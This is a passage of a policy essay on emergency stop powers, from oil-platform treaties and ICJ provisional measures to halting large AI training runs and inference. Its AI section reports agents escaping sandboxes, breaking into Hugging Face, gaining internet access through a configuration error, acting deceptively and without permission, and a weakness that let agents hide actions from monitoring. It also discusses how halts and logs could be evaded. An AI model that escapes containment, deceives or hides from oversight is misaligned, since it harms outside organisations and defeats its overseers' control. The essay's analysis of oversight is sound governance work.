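Shared safety rules do not seem to make states more likely to give inspectors strong powers. Britain and Norway each kept their own rules, yet gave their inspectors the strongest power that any of these states freely accepted. Australia and Timor-Leste shared rules at Greater Sunrise and created no such power, perhaps because common rules made it less necessary. Britain and Norway probably needed only to trust that the other side's inspectors could recognize a dangerous well.

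Apart from Iraq, where the Security Council imposed the power, only two treaties in the table give a visiting inspector any part in an emergency stop, and both are between states that share the proceeds from a field. This is probably because a false alarm would lose both partners money. If an inspector could close a rival's uranium plant, her own government would lose nothing from a false alarm and might welcome it. Greater Sunrise shows that sharing profits is not enough by itself.

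Limiting a treaty to two parties does not guarantee that inspectors can stop work either. Under the 1987 treaty that banned the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, but neither team could halt production.

But neither team had much need to. A banned missile on a truck would have been a serious breach, but the two governments would still have had weeks to argue about it. The same is usually true of stored plutonium, whereas gas in a well can kill the crew within hours. Urgency therefore explains most of the table about as well as profit does. The two explanations are hard to separate because the treaties between partners mostly concern fast dangers, while those between rivals mostly concern slow ones. None of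 these agreements covers rivals facing a danger that could kill people within hours, so the record cannot show whether rivals would refuse such a power or have never needed it.

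## Acting before the facts are agreed, and correcting a wrong stop

An inspector who asks for an emergency stop usually cannot prove that she is right. The argument for stopping anyway has four premises:

1. If the work goes on, it may do harm that nobody can undo.
2. The stop is temporary.
3. Someone will examine the facts soon.
4. If the stop was a mistake, someone can make good the loss.

All four roughly hold for the flowing well in the Gulf of Mexico. A blowout can kill the crew, the halt may last one night, the crew can test the well within hours, and most of the loss is money. But the argument can fail if any one of them doesn't hold. For instance, if nobody examines the facts, there is no clear point at which a temporary stop should end.

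The first premise is also incomplete, because stopping can do permanent harm too. An inspector who halts a gas pipeline during a January cold spell may leave people in unheated homes, and supplying extra gas in March will not undo the harm. The argument therefore holds only if the harm from waiting is harder to undo than the harm from stopping. That is usually true of a well that may be about to blow out, but an inspector at a pipeline terminal would have to compare the two harms.

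### What a court needs before it orders a stop

International courts rely on a version of this argument when a state asks for provisional measures. The judges usually rule on the request within weeks, years before they can decide the case, and by then neither side has proved much. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five conditions that the International Court of Justice now applies:

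- The Court must have jurisdiction prima facie, which means on a first look and subject to fuller argument later.
- The rights that the applicant claims must be plausible.
- The measures must have a link to those rights, so a state that complains of pollution cannot use the request to settle a quarrel about fishing.
- There must be a risk of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a final judgment could not put right.
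- The matter must be urgent, in that the risk is real and imminent.

Judges argue most about plausibility. In 2009, when Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, the Court was satisfied because the claim rested on a possible reading of the Convention against Torture. In most recent cases it has also looked for some evidence of a violation. The standard is still low. Alexianu (2024) points out in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* that a claim can be plausible without being probable. The Court granted Qatar measures against the United Arab Emirates but later dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. It also granted Equatorial Guinea measures against France, which later won the case.

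For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether such orders were binding or only advice. The *LaGrand* case settled the question. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German brothers on death row in Arizona, and the US authorities had failed to tell them that they could ask the German consulate for help. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany went to the Court on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed. The next day, without a hearing, the judges ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until they had decided the case. Arizona executed him that day.

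In June 2001 the International Court of Justice held that its provisional measures are legally binding, for the first time according to UN News (2001). The Court also found by thirteen votes to two that the United States had breached one such order, according to its own summary. A state that ignores such an order now commits a separate breach of international law, whatever happens to the rest of the case.

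The ruling seems to have made the judges more careful. In 2008 seven of them dissented from an order in a case between Georgia and Russia, arguing that because such orders were binding, the Court had to be especially careful about the conditions for granting them. Saengkrai and Yüksel examined every request up to the end of 2024, counting each measure separately. They found that after 2001 states asked for more measures, while the Court granted fewer requests in full and more in part. The change was sharpest in disputes without armed fighting or an imminent threat to life. These findings fit the theory that binding force made the Court cautious, but they don't prove it, because other things changed over the same years.

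Treaty drafters probably face a similar trade-off. If a foreign inspector's request automatically binds the inspector who receives it, that inspector's government will want stricter conditions for making such requests.

### A nuclear fuel plant and a war

In November 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The plant would make reactor fuel from mixed oxides of plutonium and uranium, known as MOX. Ireland argued that once plutonium entered the plant, some radioactive discharge into the sea would follow that nobody could reverse. Britain replied that the discharges would be tiny and that it could still decommission the plant if it lost the case, though with some difficulty and expense.

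On 3 December the tribunal declined to stop the plant. It had to consider only the short period before a separate arbitral tribunal could take over, and Britain had assured it that the plant would cause no extra sea shipments of radioactive material until October 2002. The judges did not think the situation was urgent enough to justify the order Ireland wanted. Instead they unanimously ordered both governments to consult at once, exchange information about the plant's effects on the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and, where appropriate, devise measures against pollution. Both had to report back within two weeks.

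The plant started up that month. In 2003 the arbitral tribunal suspended the case over a question of European law. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Ireland should not have taken the dispute outside the EU's own courts, and the arbitration ended in 2008. No judge decided whether the plant endangered the sea. Ireland did obtain more consultation and information than it had before. But if the tribunal had kept the plant shut until the facts were settled, the plant would have stayed shut for more than six years and the facts would still have been in dispute.

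The International Court of Justice had been similarly reluctant in 1991, when Finland asked it to halt a Danish bridge across the Great Belt, a strait leading out of the Baltic. The bridge would have been too low for the tall oil rigs that Finnish yards built. The Court saw no urgency, because it would be several years before the bridge blocked the strait. But it warned Denmark that a final judgment might require it to alter or dismantle the bridge. Saengkrai and Yüksel call this the principle of proceeding at your own risk. The principle is a sensible alternative to a stop when the host state can undo the work later, but it would be useless for a blowout.

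The order against Russia went much further. Russia had justified its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly by alleging that Ukraine was committing genocide. Two days after the invasion began, Ukraine asked the Court to declare that the Genocide Convention gave Russia no right to act on a false allegation. On 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. Gapsa (2022) notes that the judges did not ask Russia for regular reports, as they had asked Myanmar in 2020, and suggests that they may have expected Russia to disobey.

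In 2024 the Court found that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims, according to Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order to suspend the fighting probably lapsed then, because the right it protected was no longer plausible under the Genocide Convention. By that time the temporary order had lasted almost 23 months on a legal basis that turned out to be mostly wrong, though the invasion was still illegal under the general ban on the use of force.

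In another of Ukraine's cases, the Court ordered Russia in April 2017 to stop restricting the Mejlis, a body that represents the Crimean Tatars. Russia kept its ban on the Mejlis in place. Almost seven years later, in its final judgment, the Court found that Ukraine had not proved the ban to be racial discrimination, but it still held that Russia had broken international law by disobeying the order. By the same reasoning, if a treaty obliges a host state to stop work on a well, the state could not excuse a refusal by later showing that the well was sound.

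### How often states obey

Alexianu put compliance with the Court's provisional measures at around 50 per cent in 2023, and falling as the Court took on more controversial cases. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) and Beamguard both cite this estimate. Beamguard, drawing on the same research, refers to 26 recent orders. In a group that small, one order changes the rate by about four percentage points, so orders about a few wars could account for much of the decline.

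States obey final judgments more often. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 decisions by the Court and its predecessor. States carried out 25 of them, or 86 per cent, without an appeal and three after an appeal, and failed to carry out one. Compliance is lower across all subjects. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found full compliance with 80 per cent of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 per cent from then until 2004.

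This comparison probably makes provisional measures look weaker than they are. Two countries that take a boundary dispute to court often both want an answer, whereas a state asks for provisional measures because the other side is doing something it doesn't want to stop. The judges seem aware of this difficulty. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians in Gaza* reports that the Court granted at least one measure in most of 49 earlier cases with such requests, but did so less often when asked to halt military action. Stopping a well for a night is far easier for a government than stopping a war, so I would not apply the 50 per cent figure to oil platforms.

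A state that disobeys the Court risks little punishment from the Court itself. The UN Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments but has never done so, according to Garay and colleagues. The Court may not mention the breach unless the other side complains. In December 2023 it ordered Venezuela not to change the situation in a disputed region that Guyana governs. Two days later, Venezuela held a referendum on annexing the region. Magliveras (2025) observes that Guyana never complained to the Court about the referendum, and concludes that the judges would not take up such a breach on their own. Venezuela rejected a further order in May 2025.

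According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), states have disobeyed the International Court of Justice's provisional measures in about half of the cases since 2001, but have always submitted the compliance reports it demanded. Myanmar submitted twelve, totalling almost 1,600 pages, which the Court published in January 2026. Under a rule in force since February, the Court must normally publish such reports. This suggests that a treaty on emergency stops should require host states to give reasons for refusing, even if they sometimes break their duty to stop.

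An order can also help the state that obtained it even when the other state disobeys. Alexianu notes that the UN General Assembly cited the order against Russia in two resolutions, both passed by large majorities, and that other countries put more pressure on Moscow. The war continued, but Ukraine's supporters could now say that Russia was defying a court.

### Who establishes the facts

A stop based on a suspicion should last only as long as it takes to check the suspicion. On the platform, the crew can close the well, release a little mud at a time and watch the pressure. The flow should die away if it is only returning mud, but not if it is a kick. The check may take a few hours, and both inspectors can watch the same gauge.

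Disputes between governments take longer, partly because the host state holds most of the information. Grant, Kent and Trinidad argue in *Better Late Than Never* that states cannot settle a dispute properly unless both have equal access to the relevant information. They say this is why a state must assess a project's environmental effects and share the results before the project begins. The same reasoning applies to a stop. If only the American agency sees the pressure readings, Mexico cannot tell whether a decision to restart is sound.

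Under Article 19 of the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, either state in a dispute can demand an impartial fact-finding commission if the two have not agreed on another way to settle it within six months. Each state names one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. If they cannot agree on a chair within three months, either state can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If a state does not name its member within three months, the Secretary-General can appoint one person to serve as the entire commission. An uncooperative government can delay the inquiry by about nine months but cannot prevent it.

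The commission reports by majority, and the states must consider its findings in good faith but may reject them. A neighbour may ask the host state to suspend the work during consultations, but Article 19 does not extend any suspension while the commission investigates.

The Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental assessment across borders signed in Finland in 1991, has an inquiry procedure that states have used. The procedure determines only whether a proposed activity is likely to cause significant harm across a border. Each side appoints a scientific or technical expert to a commission, and the two experts choose its president. The commission should report within two months, or within four at most with an extension.

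In August 2004 Romania asked for an inquiry into the Bystroe Canal, a shipping route that Ukraine was dredging through the Danube delta. Ukraine opened the first stage to ships later that month. The inquiry commission began work in January 2005 and reported in July 2006, almost two years after the request. It concluded unanimously that the canal was likely to cause significant harm in Romania. The procedure gave the commission no power to halt the dredging during the inquiry.

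The experts were slow because they had to predict how dredging would affect water, fish and birds across a delta, which required measurements from more than one season. Finding out whether gas is entering a well is easier because investigators can measure what is already happening. The third premise is therefore strongest for a present danger at a known place and weakest for a forecast. At the illustrative $7 million a day, idling a platform for as long as Romania waited would have cost about $4.8 billion.

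### Who may restart the work

The US–Mexico emergency clause sets no minimum length for a stop. Each party keeps its right to authorise a restart, and the clause does not make that right conditional on a test, the other party's agreement or the end of the consultations. The clause would therefore allow the American authorities to halt the drilling at 2.25 and let it resume at 2.30. It is fair to ask what Mexico gains from a stop that the United States can cancel at once.

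An emergency stop happens only when the executive agencies can't be reached, so probably nobody at the American agency is available to approve a restart either. Unless US law lets the inspector on the platform lift his own order, the stop will last until an official can be reached, and the crew can test the well while they wait.

The stop also changes who has to make a decision. Before it, drilling continues unless somebody intervenes. Afterwards, the well stays shut until an identifiable official decides it is safe, knowing that a foreign inspector has put the opposite view on record. Officials sometimes sign restart approvals carelessly, but approving a restart over a written warning is still harder than failing to return a call.

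The right to restart could lead to a cycle of stops and restarts. If the American agency approves a restart at 8.00 and the Mexican inspector sees the flow return at 8.30, she has to go back to the ordinary procedure because the agencies are now available. The clause therefore gives her one stop each time the offices close.

If the same thing happened every night for a week, with drilling stopped from 2.25 until 8.00, the operator would lose about 39 hours, or 23 per cent of its working time. At $7 million a day, that is roughly $11 million. The crew would also have to restart seven times. Restarts are risky because people are changing pressures and valve settings, often when they are tired. Stopping and restarting every night could be worse than either drilling through the week or shutting the well until someone had found the cause.

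The British–Norwegian clause makes it easier for a cycle of stops and restarts to begin, because it doesn't expressly forbid a second order on the same evidence. If Norway lets the work resume on one of its platforms, a British inspector can stop it again the next time her Norwegian colleague can't be reached. Good faith should prevent her from doing this merely because she disagrees with Norway's decision. The governments must consult about the restart, but the clause doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

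A minimum period would break the cycle, but it would also prolong mistaken stops. If a treaty imposed a 24-hour minimum and the crew found a harmless cause in two hours, the remaining 22 would be wasted. It would be better for the governments to agree in advance that drilling may resume once the crew has completed a named test and both inspectors have the readings, and that a second request needs a new sign of danger. The host state would still decide whether to restart the work, but only after the inspectors had the readings.

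### Who pays for a wrong stop

Neither oil and gas emergency clause provides compensation. If the well turns out to be sound, the companies bear the loss of the night's work. General international law is unlikely to help them, because a stop that complies with the treaty is not a breach, even if it proves unnecessary. When the government suspends work on an offshore lease under American law, it normally compensates the operator with time rather than money, extending the lease by the same period unless the operator's gross negligence or wilful violation led to the suspension.

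The law on ships has dealt with the same problem for much longer. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, piracy or slave trading. Under Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention, if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the warship's government must compensate the ship for any loss, even if the boarding officers acted reasonably.

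Ships in port have a weaker claim to compensation. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, grants it only if the port authority detained or delayed the ship "unduly". In EU ports the owner has to prove this, and an appeal does not lift the detention. A government will therefore usually owe nothing if its inspector detains a ship on good evidence that later turns out to be misleading.

| Situation | When someone has to pay | What the payment covers |
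|---|---|---|
| Boarding a ship on the high seas | The suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it | The ship's loss or damage |
| Detaining a ship in port | The detention was undue | The ship's loss or damage |
| Releasing an arrested fishing boat | Before a court decides the case | A bond, which the owner may get back |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The Executive Council finds that the request was abusive | Possibly some of the cost of the inspection |
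| Oil and gas emergency stop | Never, under the emergency clauses | Nothing |

A bond, by contrast, ends the stop early. A coastal state that arrests a foreign boat for illegal fishing must release it promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If the two sides cannot agree on the amount, the boat's flag state can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which normally decides within about a month. In 2000 the tribunal reduced the bond for the *Camouco*, a fishing boat that the French navy had caught near the Crozet Islands, from the 20 million francs demanded by a French court to 8 million.

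A coastal state can accept a bond in exchange for releasing a detained fishing boat because it mainly wants to be sure of collecting a fine. A bond from the operator of a doubtful well, however large, is no substitute for closing the valve, because it does not make the well less likely to blow out. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a state may refuse to release a ship that has broken pollution rules, or send it to the nearest suitable repair yard, if letting it go would create an unreasonable threat to the marine environment.

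Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers after a challenge inspection whether the accusing state abused its right to request one. If so, the Council must examine whether that state should bear any of the financial consequences. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so nobody knows how the Council would define abuse or whether it would charge that state for the inspected factory's lost production. The International Court of Justice has been cautious about awarding even legal costs. Saengkrai and Yüksel recount that Nicaragua's breach of one order forced Costa Rica to ask for another. The Court still refused to make Nicaragua pay the legal costs of the second request, though four judges disagreed.

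One argument for making a state pay when its alarm proves false is that a government could use free alarms to annoy or delay a rival. Judges have a similar worry about requests for provisional measures. In 2025 the Court's president warned states not to use them as a litigation tactic.

Most justified requests also turn out to be false alarms. An inspector who sees a 5 per cent chance of a blowout is clearly right to ask for a 12-hour stop, but in 19 of every 20 such cases the well will turn out to be safe. Under the rule for boarding ships, her government would pay $3.5 million for each false alarm, or $66.5 million for all 19. That is worth paying if the twentieth stop prevents a $10 billion disaster. But her superiors will see the 19 bills and won't see the blowout that was prevented.

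The size of the payment matters too. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the harm from a blowout would fall on Mexico. The table shows how likely a blowout would have to be for Mexico to gain from asking for a stop, if Mexico paid only for false alarms.

| What Mexico pays after a false alarm | Mexico gains from asking if the chance of a blowout is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| 40 per cent of the cost of the stop | 0.035% |
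| The whole cost | 0.087% |

For the two countries together, a stop is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.035 per cent. Mexico asks for too many stops if it pays no compensation, and if it pays full compensation it does not report some dangers that both countries would want reported. It asks at the right point if its share of the cost matches its share of the harm. Real governments could not calculate those shares so precisely, and a cautious official would probably want more certainty than the thresholds in the table require.

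A payment that depends on the inspector's conduct would do less damage. Her government would pay only if no competent inspector would have requested a stop given the signs she had at the time. Like the port rules, this would discourage invented alarms without penalising honest mistakes. Someone would have to judge the request afterwards, and the British–Norwegian Conciliation Board would be more useful for this than the US–Mexico procedure because the Board's decisions bind both governments.

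The rule would also have to cover refusals. In the Gulf, the American inspector gives the order to stop, so the operator may seek compensation first from the United States. If the United States has to pay whenever he stops a sound well, but pays nothing when he wrongly refuses a request to stop work and the well happens to hold, he has one more reason to refuse.

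## What stopping a large computing project involves

The scope of a stop order is fairly clear on an oil platform, because the drill is either turning or it isn't. A large computing project usually does several things at once. The operator may be training one model, testing a second, letting its staff use a third and selling access to a fourth, and halting any one of these leaves the others running.

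*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates restrictions on training, post-training (further training that refines a model after its main run) and inference (running a trained model). It points out that once a dangerous system exists, measures against training matter less and governments have to concentrate on inference. An inspecting state that asks only for "the project" to stop leaves the operator to guess which of these activities it wants stopped.

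### What stops and what carries on

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Halting a training run leaves the saved copy of the weights as capable as it was before the halt, and anyone who holds that copy can run it on far fewer chips than the training needed. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Somebody therefore has to decide what happens to the copies. In July 2026, AI systems being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal research prototype, and restricted research access to it (OpenAI, 2026). That was probably better than deleting it, because investigators may still need to examine the weights.

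A halt is harder to complete when the model is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running commands or calling online services. OpenAI confines agents to closed-off computing environments, called sandboxes, for some training and tests. If an agent gets out, stopping the model prevents new actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. A program it has started on someone else's server keeps running, and a password it has copied still works. The operator has to cancel the agent's own credentials and warn the owners of the outside systems, who must do the rest of the cleanup. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

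Companies also use models internally, often to write code and run experiments. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work on one task for a long time. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Withdrawing such a model from staff doesn't remove the code it has already written, some of which may be running in the company's systems.

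An operator can close a public service by refusing all requests, or it can stop a single task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a suspicious task in ChatGPT until the user has reviewed it. For customers whose software connects directly to the model, the task stops. Closing the whole service does more damage, because businesses and hospitals may depend on it. Closure also affects only the copies that the operator controls. If a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded, even if ordered to.

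Cancelling a release doesn't get rid of the model either. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests was sometimes deceptive about its actions and went ahead with tasks without permission. The company still hopes to train later models from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger Zvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

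Barnett and colleagues think it is relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that has spread to personal computers. They suggest further research into approaches such as switching off parts of the electricity grid.

### Pausing a training run and starting it again

Long training runs often stop without anyone ordering it, because with many thousands of chips, some are bound to fail. Operators prepare for this by regularly saving a checkpoint, a set of files with everything the run needs to continue. It contains the weights, some running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, and the run's place in the training data. A planned pause uses the same system:

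1. The operator tells the software that controls the run to stop after the current step, which usually takes seconds.
2. The chips write a checkpoint to storage.
3. The operator checks that the files are complete, and the chips go idle or start other work.
4. To resume, the operator assigns chips to the run, tests them and loads the checkpoint.
5. The run continues with the next batch of data.

Suppose the model has a trillion weights, and the checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each: the weight itself and two running averages. The checkpoint is then 12 terabytes, and saving it at 100 gigabytes a second takes two minutes. Loading it might take about as long, but testing and reconnecting thousands of chips could make the whole restart take an hour or so.

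A planned pause loses almost no work. If someone cuts the power, the run loses all work since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, that is half an hour of work on average and an hour at most.

Reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of training that OpenAI paused in 2026, is a little harder to stop cleanly. The model attempts tasks, often with tools in a sandbox, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Some attempts last for hours, and the operator may have to throw away any that are unfinished when training stops.

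Stopping a training run abruptly is less dangerous than stopping a drill, because there is no well to keep under control. Even so, an inspector should not ask for power to the whole building to be cut. The cooling should stay on while the machines are hot, and so should the monitoring systems, because their records show what the model did.

OpenAI can now stop the output of models in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

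Stopping takes longer when people have to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out rules under which the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. So up to an hour could pass before anyone gave the instruction that takes 35 seconds to carry out.

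The 30-minute rule is sensible because it resolves doubt in favour of stopping. But it helps only if the monitoring covers the activity and the staff take the signs seriously. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What idle chips cost

Suppose a project uses 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2 to $3 an hour. Actual prices depend on the chip and the contract, so this is only an illustration. Over 12 hours, the idle chips cost

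100,000 × 12 × $2 = $2.4 million at the lower price, and $3.6 million at the higher one.

That is close to the $3.5 million assumed earlier for a 12-hour stop on an oil platform. By the same expected-cost rule, even a small chance of a disaster would justify stopping the computing project.

| Length of the halt | At $2 per chip-hour | At $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |
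| 11 days | $53 million | $79 million |
| 2 weeks | $67 million | $101 million |

These figures are probably too high for most halts, because the operator can run other jobs on the chips. An operator that owns its chips also spends less on electricity while they are idle. If an idle chip draws 1.2 kilowatts less than a busy one and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, idling 100,000 chips for 12 hours saves about $115,000.

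Permanent safeguards can easily use more computing power than a short halt would lose. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitored. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 busy chips for 60 hours uses as much computing power as would be lost by leaving them idle for 12 hours.

Stopping a project can also mean falling behind a rival, a loss that can't be calculated from prices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), citing what would happen if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued.

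A 12-hour halt would hardly affect that competition, but a halt of several months might. How much ground a company loses also depends on what its rival does. After OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic now had enough of a lead to hold back its next large models until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. If both companies stop, neither falls behind the other, though both could lose ground to a third.

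### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its work twice in 2026, first after the Hugging Face break-in and again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement on the September pause.

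| What OpenAI stopped | When the work resumed |
|---|---|
| Inference in research clusters where frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access (July) | Case by case; a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| RL training on its latest models intended for release (summer) | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned RL run (summer) | 28 August |
| RL training and internal inference of its frontier models (September) | 1 October, after 11 days |

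The summer pause had no single end date. On 1 September, after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI also wrote that it "did not halt all research", because some workloads resumed under stronger controls while others stayed paused. A government that asked for a halt and was told that "training is paused" would need to ask which training runs had stopped.

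Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company then fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company now uses for training and evaluation.

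The crew of an oil platform can close a well and watch the pressure without drilling further. But OpenAI probably could not have tested its defences properly without running capable models against them, so the checks that made it safer to resume involved some of the same danger as the work it had paused. An order to switch off every model would have prevented those checks.

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack into computer systems, from 23 July.

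All these halts were voluntary, and the companies reported on themselves. They chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to start again. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the fixes.

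OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so anyone relying on that announcement would have learned of the restart 22 days late.

OpenAI has since moved towards requiring reasons for continuing a training run as well as for stopping it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards from training through to public release. These are still the company's own policies, and Anthropic's withdrawn commitment shows that a company can change such a policy under competitive pressure.

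### How an outsider could confirm a halt

Power use is the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts when busy and 0.3 when idle. If 100,000 busy chips all stopped, their consumption would fall from 150 megawatts to 30, and a meter at the grid connection would show the drop within minutes. But if the reading settled at 36 megawatts, 5,000 chips could still be busy, enough to run many copies of a finished model. A big fall in power use is therefore good evidence that a full-scale training run has stopped, but weak evidence that every agent has.

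Measuring power use doesn't help verify a halt that covers only one run. If the operator stops that run and gives the chips to another team, power use hardly changes, even though the operator has done what it promised.

Monitoring network traffic can fill part of that gap. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, often in a regular pattern that a sensor inside the data centre could detect. External traffic can show whether a public service is still running or an agent is still contacting other systems. But encryption hides the contents, so a copy of the weights leaving the building may look like an ordinary backup. At ten gigabits a second, two terabytes would leave in under half an hour, possibly before anyone asked for a stop. Sensors also miss connections that nobody knew about, and OpenAI's test agents found such routes to the internet.

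The software that assigns work to the chips keeps a more specific record, a log of each job, which could show when a particular training run stopped and what the chips did next. But the operator controls the log and could alter it. Barnett and colleagues warn that monitoring by software may be easier to subvert than other methods, and they give it the lowest of their three grades for technical readiness. They give the same grade to monitoring built into the chips, which would be harder to tamper with. Even an accurate log from one data centre would not show whether a copy of the model was running in another.

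People on site can compare the chips with the inventory, watch the operator stop the run and question the staff. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to regular inspections or continuous monitoring of data centres, but a government still has to let the inspectors in. An inspector can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it, so she needs the logs and someone who can explain them. Staff who report wrongdoing may be the best source on undeclared sites or false records, if they have a safe way to come forward.

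*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine export controls and a register of chips with technical measures, such as caps on the amount of computation and licences that chips would need to keep working. The paper acknowledges that some of this is not ready to use, particularly the parts that require changes to the hardware.

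Their pause is closer to a standing ban than to an emergency stop, because it depends on the size of a training run and not on a sign of danger. They chose size because it is measurable, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. They cite proposed limits of 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster of chips and 10²⁵ operations in total for a training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would be at the first limit and, at full speed, would reach the second in about 28 hours. Real training runs are slower, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but a monthly inspection could still come weeks after the run had passed the limit.

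## What governments can now ask of each other about dangerous AI work

No government appears to have published an agreement that lets it ask another to stop a large computing project. The closest arrangement is between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

### The American and Chinese texts

Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington on 25 September. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late that night, and China's State Council published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews.com quotes the AI passages from both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

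| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Established | Agreed |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference seems harmless for now, but it could matter if one side later claimed that the two countries' AI communication channel covered only the most advanced systems.

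China's commerce ministry placed the AI talks under the US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Those consultations were led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had already held a first session. This gives the AI talks senior officials who meet regularly, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

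Neither passage defines an incident, requires anyone to report one or sets a deadline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that nobody knew which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

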